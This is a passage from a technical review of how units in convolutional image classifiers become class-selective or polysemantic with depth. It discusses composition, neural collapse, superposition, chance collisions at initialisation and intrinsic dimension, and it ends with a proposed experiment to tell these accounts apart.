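Taylor and Xu tested 100 AlexNets and 100 ResNet-50s with random weights and found a much smaller decline. Stacking convolutions therefore mixes colour and shape a little, but most of the joint coding comes from training. Taylor and Xu also considered whether the trained networks had just learned natural pairings, such as yellow with bananas. Redrawing the training images in the style of randomly chosen paintings removes these pairings, but a ResNet-50 trained on such images showed at least as steep a decline.

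This last result is hard to explain by the class labels alone. Colour no longer helps to identify objects in the restyled images, so a network that kept only what it needed to predict the labels could discard it. But the network represented colour in late layers and combined it with shape. Composition explains this more easily, if it includes learned filters. However, all the trained networks had learned to classify, so the comparison doesn't show whether training without labels would produce the same joint coding of colour and shape.

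A whole layer can also change without a corresponding change in its units. Taylor and Xu's measure shows almost complete independence between colour and shape in the first layer, but they discuss an earlier study that found single units there sensitive to both colour and orientation. Both findings can be true if, for every unit that detects vertical red-green edges, another detects vertical blue-yellow edges. The layer as a whole then treats colours the same way for every shape, even though each unit combines colour with shape.

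### Where classes separate

Training for classification should bring images of the same class together near the output. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for where this happens in ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. They took 300 images from each of 300 ImageNet classes and found each image's 30 nearest neighbours in successive layers. By chance, about 0.3% of the neighbours would belong to the image's own class.

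The share was still only 10% at layer 142, the end of conv4_x, then rose to 72% over the last few layers. Doimo and colleagues repeated the test on ten other networks, including VGGs, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, and the share rose late and sharply in those too. The average class selectivity of ResNet-50's units also increases most between conv4_x and conv5_x.

Doimo and colleagues also looked for clusters of images without using the labels:

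| Layer of ResNet-152 | Main clusters |
|---|---|
| Input | light images and dark images |
| 34 | a single cluster |
| 97 to 142 | animals and artefacts |
| 148 | smaller groups, including insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| Output | mostly single classes |

The network stops separating light images from dark ones early, which fits the classification objective because brightness is a poor guide to class. The division into animals and artefacts is not among the labels and appears about 45 layers before the classes separate. Units that respond to fur or straight edges could produce this division without being selective for any one class. Composition could account for the middle layers, but the objective may also contribute, because separating animals from artefacts helps a network tell dogs from lorries.

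The jump at the end may look sharper than the underlying change. Nearest neighbours depend on all the differences between images, so a layer can contain enough information to separate cats from dogs while lighting and background still determine which images are closest. When the class differences outweigh the others, the neighbours change quickly. Doimo and colleagues note that other measures of similarity between layers show smoother changes. They also used the networks' training images, which probably cluster more tightly by class than new images would.

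### Information in single units of VGG-16

Whole-layer clusters can't show what single units respond to. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured this in VGG-16 for four visual properties and for the image's category. They sampled 250 units per layer, showed the network 1,500 ImageNet validation images, and computed how much a unit's response $Y$ reveals about a property $X$ of the image region it covers:

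$$U = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the property and the response, and $H$ is the entropy of the property. $U$ is 0 if the response gives no information about the property and 1 if it determines the property.

| Property | Highest in | Course over the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | first layer | falls throughout |
| Contrast | third convolutional layer | falls steeply after the peak |
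| Orientation of the main edge | fifth convolutional layer | falls steeply after the peak |
| Orientations of the two main edges (corners) | fifth convolutional layer | falls more slowly |
| Category | last fully connected layers | flat for about half the depth, then rises, most steeply in the fully connected layers |

The order of the peaks is consistent with composition. Contrast information peaks in conv2_1, where the receptive field is 10 pixels wide, and edge and corner information peaks in conv3_1, where it is 24 pixels wide. Composition doesn't explain why the information declines after each peak, since units in later layers could in principle keep it.

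Some of the fall could come from the growing receptive field. A late unit's response to a small bright spot reveals little about the average brightness of its receptive field, which covers most of the image. To separate this effect from that of training, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks, with trained weights up to some layer and random weights after it. Information about contrast kept growing through the random convolutional layers but fell in the fully trained network, so its loss results from training. Information about orientation fell even through the random layers, but less than in the trained network, which suggests that both architecture and training contribute.

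This need not conflict with the simple features that Fel and colleagues found at the end of ResNet-50, because the networks and measures differ. A layer can retain a property in combinations of units even when single units carry little information about it, and Muratore and colleagues tested combinations only for categories. They trained linear classifiers to tell ten ImageNet categories apart using 100 units at a time. In the first half of VGG-16, the classifiers did about as well when the network had random weights as when it was trained. After that, accuracy rose in the trained network along with the category information in its single units.

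The category result for single units is somewhat uncertain. If the 1,500 images came from all 1,000 classes, each class had only one or two, which is very few for estimating mutual information, even with Muratore and colleagues' correction. However, the random network showed no trend, which makes it less likely that the small samples caused the late rise, and the separate test with ten categories also supports the rise.

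Another way to study the units is to count how many must be read together to obtain a piece of information about the class. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) proposes the average of this count over all such pieces as a measure of how a layer spreads its information. The Bernstein Network (2023), a research network for computational neuroscience, describes a study of this kind on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Fewer units shared the information in layers closer to the output.

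Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) report a seemingly contrary result in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*. In the first layer of their network, units mostly repeated one another's information, while in the last layer, groups of units provided information that their members didn't provide separately. They nevertheless interpret the last layer as class-specific. The two results are compatible if the information in late layers involves few units but requires reading them together. Their network classified digits, however, so it is a weak guide to ImageNet classifiers.

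### Lost detail in trained and untrained networks

The classification objective doesn't reward a network for keeping details that don't affect the class, such as the exact pattern of spots on a Dalmatian. *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (Badger, 2022) tests how much of this detail ResNet-50 retains by adjusting random pixels until a chosen layer responds almost as it does to a photograph of a Dalmatian. If the layer retains the spots in an accessible form, they should reappear in the reconstructed image.

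Reconstructions from layers up to conv3_x showed the dog's original spots. Those from conv4_x and conv5_x still showed a dog, but with different spots. The original spots disappeared at the same stage in an untrained ResNet-50, so the loss of detail seems to come largely from the architecture rather than the classification objective. Training made reconstructions from early layers clearer, but in late layers it produced a plausible dog without restoring the original detail.

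Badger argues that very different images can produce nearly the same responses in a late layer. In conv5_x of the untrained network, for example, the reconstructed image moved further from the photograph while its responses moved closer to the photograph's. The number of responses does not limit reconstruction, since conv4_x produces over 369,000 for an image of about 268,000 numbers.

A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is gone, because another search might have found the spots. Badger also judged the reconstructions mostly by eye, on few images. But the untrained network lost the same detail, so such losses are poor evidence that the classification objective causes them unless the study also tests an untrained network.

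### Neural collapse and why it permits unselective units

With long enough training, the pull of the objective on the last hidden layer leads to a very regular arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and continued after the networks had learned to classify practically all the training images correctly. They observed four changes, which together they call neural collapse:

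- The activations for images of the same class converge on the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The output weights for each class line up with its mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The angle between class means follows from this symmetry. Let $v_1, \dots, v_C$ be the means of $C$ classes, measured from the overall mean and scaled to length 1. They add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine, so

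$$0 = \Big\|\sum_{c} v_c\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With three classes, the cosine is −0.5 and the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With 1,000 classes, it is −1/999, or about −0.001, so the means are almost exactly at right angles.

Neural collapse concerns only distances and angles, which rotating the layer does not change, so it does not imply that each class has its own unit. The next layer's weights can undo the rotation exactly, as with AlexNet's conv5, so the class scores can stay the same too.

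Two invented layers with four units each illustrate this. The table gives their responses to four fully collapsed, equally common classes.

| Class | Responses of the four units in layer A | Responses of the four units in layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

In both layers, any two classes differ in exactly two units, so all the distances are $\sqrt{2}$. Layer B is a rotated copy of layer A with a constant added to keep the responses from going negative, so a ReLU layer could produce either. Every unit in layer A has a class selectivity index of 1. In layer B, one unit responds to every class and has an index of 0. The other three each respond to two classes, and their index is

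$$\frac{1 - 1/3}{1 + 1/3} = 0.5$$

With 1,000 classes, the same construction gives one unit that is always on and 999 units that each respond to 500 classes, each with an index of about 0.33. Both arrangements satisfy neural collapse perfectly. In the last two convolutional layers of Leavitt and Morcos's penalised networks, single units became less selective but class-selective directions survived, so these layers may have moved towards something like layer B.

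The objective therefore explains why classes separate near the output, but not why single units become selective for them. Explaining this selectivity requires a reason for the classes to align with individual units.

Neural collapse is also an extreme that the networks in most studies of units probably haven't reached. Papyan and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with 600 images per class and without the random cropping and flipping that make training images harder to memorise. They measured only the last hidden layer. Later work has extended the idea to other layers and settings, and research continues in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) and *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026).

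### Untrained networks, training without labels and other labels

Even without training, the architecture causes networks to lose fine detail with depth and combine colour and shape slightly. But single units in an untrained VGG-16 don't become more informative about the category in deeper layers, so class selectivity depends on training. This is consistent with the explanation from composition, because random early filters give late units no useful parts to combine.

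Training without labels is a better way to separate the explanations, because early layers still learn useful features when labels play no role. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50s trained to classify CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes with ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 using SimCLR, which needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give the two versions similar representations and different images dissimilar ones.

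The networks trained on labels and the SimCLR networks, trained without them, had similar representations through the early and middle blocks, then diverged quickly in the last stage. In both, a linear classifier separated the ten classes better with each successive block, so class information accumulates even without labels. The layers' similarity to the class structure, measured with CKA, also rose in both, but much faster in the last stage of the networks trained on labels. In that stage, the SimCLR networks instead became less sensitive to the alterations used in their training.

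This is the clearest evidence that composition and the classification objective explain different parts of the trend. Up to the last stage, much of the trend appears without labels, as composition predicts, but the steep rise at the end depends on them. However, SimCLR also has its own objective, and Grigg and colleagues found that learning to ignore its alterations to images helps to separate the classes. The similarity in the middle layers may therefore come partly from related objectives.

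Networks trained with and without labels also rely on texture to a similar degree and make similar errors, according to *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020). But similar layers and behaviour don't guarantee similar units. Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNets trained without labels by older methods and found many texture detectors in conv5 but few object detectors. Nobody has yet settled whether single units in a SimCLR network follow the usual class selectivity curve up to the last stage, because Grigg and colleagues measured only whole layers.

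If the classification objective causes the rise in specialisation in late layers, changing the labels should mainly affect those layers. Scene labels produced more object detectors in the last convolutional layer than ImageNet's labels did, and in Yosinski and colleagues' transfer experiments, specificity to the original task reduced performance most in the last layers. Doimo and colleagues report that classes separate more smoothly on simple datasets such as CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, which they attribute to the lack of a deep hierarchy of categories like ImageNet's.

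In most of these comparisons, the images change along with the labels, so either could be the cause. A cleaner experiment would train the same architecture twice on the same photographs, once with object classes and once with labels for the dominant colour, and then measure every unit's selectivity for both sets of labels. If the objective causes the late rise, selectivity for colour should rise near the output of the network trained on colours. If composition explains the features in the middle layers, units for textures and parts should appear at similar depths in both networks, provided that such units are useful at all for the colour task.

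## Explanations from limited capacity and from the choice of basis

Composition and the classification objective help explain which features a layer represents. They don't explain why a feature would align with a single unit, or why one unit in ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Such mixing could arise because a layer has too few units for all its features, or because one unit came to represent two features by chance. The architecture also determines whether anything favours aligning features with single units.

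### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they knew. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to reconstruct it:

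$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

With two features and one dimension, the network can represent only the more important feature, $W = [1, 0]$, or store both with opposite signs, $W = [1, -1]$. In the second arrangement, if only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$. The outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which match the inputs. If the second feature is also active, at 0.5, then $h = 0.3$ and the outputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. Sharing the dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active at once.

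Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and $I \leq 1$. If the network ignores the second feature and always outputs its average value, the expected loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If the features share the dimension, it is $(1+I)\,p^2/6$. Sharing is better when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

For equally important features, this means each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important, the limit is 16%. Rare features are therefore well suited to sharing, but unimportant ones have to be even rarer to be worth storing. In the trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of abrupt switch between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

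The ReLU at the output is essential. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare ways of reading two features back from one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both, while any linear readout misses at least half the variance of each.

In larger versions of the model, one can ask what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

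$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (W_i \cdot W_k)^2}$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature with its own dimension has $D_i = 1$, a feature in an opposite-sign pair has 1/2, and an ignored feature has 0. When the features are packed efficiently, these fractions add up to $m$. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the fractions as a budget. In its toy model, the best allocation gives the most important features a full dimension each, makes less important ones share dimensions, and leaves out the rest.

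### What limited capacity predicts about depth

If the features at every depth are equally rare and equally important, the amount of sharing depends on the number of useful features per unit. Polysemanticity should then rise with depth only if the number of useful features grows faster than layer width. ResNet-50's stages have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 output channels, an eightfold increase. The table starts from a hypothetical 1,000 useful features in the first stage and shows features per unit for three rates of growth.

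| Growth in useful features per stage | conv2_x | conv3_x | conv4_x | conv5_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 times | 3.9 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 13.2 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A few hundred textures and curves can combine into a great many object parts, which suggests fast growth. But growth may be slower because the classification objective gives the network no reason to keep combinations that don't help tell the classes apart.

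The prediction also depends on the network. AlexNet narrows from 384 units in conv4 to 256 in conv5, so conv5 would have to represent more features per unit even if the number of useful features stayed the same. VGG-16 has 512 units per layer in both of its last two blocks, so comparing those blocks is a better way to look for an effect of depth than comparing layers in ResNet-50.

However, features are not equally rare at every depth. At any one position in an image, some kind of edge is much more likely to appear than a dog's snout. If late features are rarer, they interfere less when they share a unit, so polysemanticity could rise even with a constant number of features per unit. Elhage and colleagues gave a model 400 features and 30 dimensions. With so many more features than dimensions, the exact number of features made no difference. Sparsity alone determined how many features each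 dimension stored, and the model did not store the rest. If real layers have a similar excess of features, adding more useful ones would not make their units more polysemantic.

Correlations between features have the opposite effect. When two features usually occur together and there isn't room for both, the toy model stores their sum as a single feature. A dog's ears, snout and fur often appear together, so a late layer could save room by merging some of them into one direction for dogs. The units would then be less mixed, but the layer would lose some detail.

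Limited capacity would explain why units seem more specialised in wider networks and layers, as in the SemanticLens results. This is weak evidence for superposition, though, because features are also less likely to share a unit by chance in wider layers.

### Intrinsic dimension is not a count of features

Nobody has counted the features in each layer. Intrinsic dimension is easier to measure, but it is a different quantity. It is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. For example, points along a curved wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although each has three coordinates in the room.

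Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances between images in a layer. For image $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. In a space of many dimensions, the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The most likely dimension for $N$ images is

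$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

so if the second neighbour is typically 5% further away than the first, the estimate is about 20, and if it is 1% further away, about 100.

They applied this to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the VGGs and ResNets, the estimate rose to a peak of 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell. In the last hidden layer, it ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in four convolutional networks with three different estimators. The estimates peaked at 22% to 24% of the depth in AlexNet and VGG-16 and at 43% to 47% in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The pattern depends on training. Ansuini and colleagues found a flat curve in a VGG-16 with random weights,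 and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in an untrained ResNet-152 the estimate fell with depth without first rising.

The early rise can't be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and shortcut connections are all Lipschitz functions, meaning they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such functions can't increase the intrinsic dimension. The estimators also greatly underestimate the true value when it is large. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely follow how evenly a layer's variance is spread over linear directions. On this reading, activity spreads over more directions in early layers and concentrates in fewer directions later.

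Even a perfect estimate of intrinsic dimension wouldn't give the number of features. Photographs of one straight line at different angles have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but a layer could represent them with eight features, one for each range of angles. A layer can therefore gain features while its intrinsic dimension stays the same or falls. Similarly, Ansuini and colleagues note that about ten dimensions are enough to give 1,000 classes separate binary codes, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

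The late fall in intrinsic dimension is compatible with either more or less superposition, so it doesn't show that late layers have plenty of room. Suppose a layer has 5,000 features and every image activates 15 of them, at varying strengths. Small changes to an image then move its point in 15 directions, so the intrinsic dimension is 15. If the next layer has 10,000 features and each image activates ten, the intrinsic dimension falls to 10 while the number of features doubles. Each feature is also active on a smaller share of images, on average, and this rarity favours superposition in the toy model.

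The published curves are also limited for this purpose because they exclude differences between categories, which late features mostly serve to represent. To compare layers, Ansuini and colleagues measured images within each of seven large ImageNet categories and averaged the results.

A count of linear directions would be more relevant than the intrinsic dimension, because superposition concerns directions. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, the intrinsic dimension is about 18, but about 200 principal components account for 90% of the variance. The layer has 4,096 units, so by this measure it doesn't seem crowded with features. But the remaining 10% of the variance could contain thousands of rare features, each contributing very little.

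### Collisions at initialisation

Two unrelated features can also end up on the same unit even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) trace this to the network's random initial weights. By chance, one unit responds slightly more to a feature than the others do, and training amplifies the difference. If something also keeps activity sparse, that unit gradually takes over the whole feature. A unit that starts with the strongest response to both dogs and aeroplanes may therefore end up representing both.

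For $n$ features and $m$ units, each pair of features has a probability of $1/m$ of starting out strongest in the same unit, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m}$$

If each of 200 features were assigned at random to one of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage, the expected number of pairs sharing a unit would be 19,900/2,048, or about 10, even though there are ten times as many units as features. The layer would need about 20,000 units to bring the expected number below one.

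Lecomte and colleagues tested the idea in a network similar to the one Elhage and colleagues used, with a penalty on activity to keep it sparse. About half of the collisions should last, because the output ReLU can separate two features only if they have opposite signs. With 256 features, this predicts about 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 units and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The observed numbers followed this trend.

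Some of the toy network's assumptions don't hold for convolutional classifiers. Its hidden units can be negative, but the output of a ReLU can't, so two features can't share a unit followed by a ReLU by having opposite signs. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that features could also share a unit harmlessly if they never occur in the same context, as with digital clocks and cauliflowers. Their training data contained only one feature at a time, which makes every collision of opposite signs harmless. If features often occurred together, separating them would reduce the training loss. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers also don't have the penalty on activity, and it is an open question whether a ReLU alone produces the same winner-takes-all process.

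Chance collisions predict a trend with depth that is easy to calculate. If every stage of ResNet-50 had 200 features, the expected number of colliding pairs would fall from 78 in conv2_x to 10 in conv5_x, or from about 30 per 100 units to 0.5. For large $n$, the number of pairs per unit is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^2$$

so it depends on the number of features per unit, just as crowding does. Both accounts therefore predict that polysemanticity rises with depth if features multiply faster than units and falls if they don't. The direction of the trend can't tell them apart.

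The amount of polysemanticity is more informative. O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the units they analysed in a 2,048-unit layer of InceptionV3. Ten colliding pairs of features could affect at most ten units. For chance to produce one pair for every two units, the layer would need about 2,000 features, which would leave hardly any spare capacity. If mixing is as common as the study suggests, chance collisions are unlikely to fully explain it in a layer with plenty of spare capacity. But this argument relies on the study's count, which depends on its distance threshold. Chance and crowding can also both cause polysemanticity. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of the work, presents chance as a second origin alongside crowding.

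### Why ReLU favours single units

In a linear network, single units would have no special status, because the next layer's weights could undo any rotation of the activations. ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately.

Suppose a layer has two units and two features, dogs and wheels. If each feature has its own unit, a dog at full strength gives (1, 0) and a wheel gives (0, 1), and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. If the layer is rotated by 45 degrees before the ReLU, a dog gives (0.71, 0.71) and a wheel gives (−0.71, 0.71). The ReLU then changes the wheel's response to (0, 0.71). This raises the wheel's reading along the dog direction from 0 to 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, the same as a dog at half strength. Features that line up with units avoid this interference, so the units form a privileged basis.

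When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, many units came to represent one feature each. As the features became sparser, more units became polysemantic, and some networks had both kinds. In a related model that had to compute absolute values, the units for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many other units had one main feature and one or more weaker ones. Their strongest responses were nearly always to the main feature, while their moderate responses were to a mix of features. The Polysemanticity Index can miss this mixing.

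A privileged basis makes alignment more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the rotated example, adding 0.71 to the first unit would keep all its responses positive, so the ReLU would have no effect. When the toy model had a bias in its hidden layer, it also shifted all its units into the positive range, where they behave linearly. Rotating AlexNet's conv5 removed most of the matches with named concepts, which is good evidence that features in real layers align with individual units to a considerable extent.

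Shortcut connections could weaken the alignment between features and units, although I know of no direct measurement in ResNets. Transformers have a similar pathway, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues treat it as having no privileged basis because no activation function acts on it. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU after each addition, so its block outputs do have a privileged basis. However, the signal $x$ that arrives through the shortcut has usually passed through a ReLU already, so it can't be negative. If the block's contribution $F(x)$ is small or positive, the sum stays positive and the ReLU does nothing, which removes the reason for features to align with units. Each channel also sums the outputs of several blocks in a stage, and a later block may add an unrelated feature to a channel that already represents one.

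The layers inside a block have no shortcut around their ReLU, so their units may be purer than those at the block's output. Comparing the two sets of units in the same network would test this with fairly little compute, as long as the comparison accounts for the layers' different widths.

### Polysemanticity and superposition can occur separately

The invented four-class layer that illustrated neural collapse is polysemantic without superposition. Its classes are zebras, teapots, buses and clocks, and three of its four units respond to two classes each, for example zebras and buses. The layer has enough dimensions for its four features, and a weighted sum of the units can recover each class exactly, but the features don't line up with the units. A rotation can make every unit polysemantic without making the feature directions overlap, so Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap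 between those directions and by whether the features can be read back.

For the reverse case, take two units that represent three edge orientations:

| Edge | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Horizontal | 0 | 1 |

If only one edge is present at a time, at full strength, a readout with a ReLU can recover all three. For instance, $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ is 0.4 for the diagonal edge and 0 for the others. The layer is in superposition because it represents three features in two dimensions. Yet each unit responds to a range of neighbouring orientations, and most people would call it a good edge detector. When a vertical and a horizontal edge occur together, superposition causes interference, and the readout gives a false positive for the diagonal edge.

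This example counts as superposition only if each orientation is treated as a separate feature, rather than all three as one feature with a continuous value. Early layers contain many families of this kind, such as edges and curves at different angles, so a low rate of polysemantic units there doesn't rule out superposition.

Hesse and colleagues split some ResNet-50 units in two, but their result doesn't establish why those units responded to unrelated inputs either. The network could have more features to represent than units, two features could have landed on the same unit by chance, or the features could lie along directions that don't match individual units.

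### Shared units and model size

A layer's average polysemanticity may hide two groups of units that change in opposite directions. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues found such a split when they compared models of different sizes (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, 2026). They looked for "Rosetta neurons", units in independently trained models that respond similarly to the same inputs. Two units match if each is the other's closest counterpart, measured by the correlation of their activations.

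In vision models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the units therefore multiplied the matches by about 1.4 to 1.6, so larger models had more shared units, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. For OpenCLIP models, GPT-5.4 classified each unit by whether the 20 images that most activated it showed one coherent feature. As model size increased, the fraction of units that passed this test rose among the shared units and fell among the rest.

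Dravid and colleagues explain this with a capacity limit like that of Scherlis and colleagues. They assume that the importance of the feature ranked $r$ falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and that a model with $N$ units has a capacity proportional to $N$ for isolating features in single units. The best allocation isolates a number of features proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$. As $N$ grows, the important features become purer, but the number of less important features that remain mixed also grows. An exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Important features should also be easier to match across models, because models isolate the same important features but mix the unimportant ones in different ways.

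The study compares whole transformers of different sizes, not layers at different depths within one model, so it doesn't show that late layers in a convolutional classifier split in the same way. But ResNet-50's stages grow eightfold in width, so shared and unshared units would be worth reporting separately for each stage. A flat average could hide a rise in one group and a fall in the other. The theory also assumes superposition, so its good fit to the counts doesn't rule out other reasons for the split.

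### An experiment that could separate the accounts

The main obstacle is that nobody knows how many features a layer of an ImageNet classifier has. One way to avoid this problem is to train convolutional networks to detect known patterns pasted into photographs. The experimenter then controls the number of patterns, how often each occurs and how heavily training penalises errors on each one. Showing the patterns one at a time reveals exactly which ones each unit responds to, without relying on the images that activate the unit most or on a list of concepts.

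All layers should have the same width at first, so that depth and width don't change together. If the number of patterns stays fixed and polysemanticity still changes once the receptive fields cover a whole pattern, something other than the number of features or the width is causing the change. A second task could require the network to recognise combinations of patterns, which would increase the number of useful features only in later layers. The accounts then predict different results for three further changes.

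| Change | Limited capacity | Chance collisions | Weakly privileged basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the width of one layer | mixing falls, and disappears once there is room for every feature | share of mixed units falls to about a quarter | little change |
| Train again from new random weights | pairs that rarely occur together share units again and again | different pairs share units | different mixtures |
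| Remove the shortcut connections | no direct effect | no direct effect | mixing falls |

The first row is the most useful for telling crowding from chance. Because 512 units have room for all 200 patterns, limited capacity predicts no mixing. Chance predicts about 39 colliding pairs before training, and about 19 with 1,024 units. The second row works because correlations strongly influence which features share a dimension in the toy model. It requires some pairs of patterns to occur together more often than others. If no two patterns ever appear in the same image, all pairs are equally suitable for sharing, and crowding, like chance, would produce different pairs each time.

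Lecomte and colleagues propose a way to repair a unit with a chance collision, which could also serve as an additional check on whether the collision was accidental. The method duplicates the unit, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and trains for a few more steps. If the collision was accidental, each copy may come to represent one of the features. However, the copies might also separate in a crowded layer, because the duplicate adds room. Duplicating an unmixed unit as well would help distinguish the two cases. In a crowded layer, the spare copy should come to represent features that previously shared other units, while in a layer with enough room it should have nothing new to represent.
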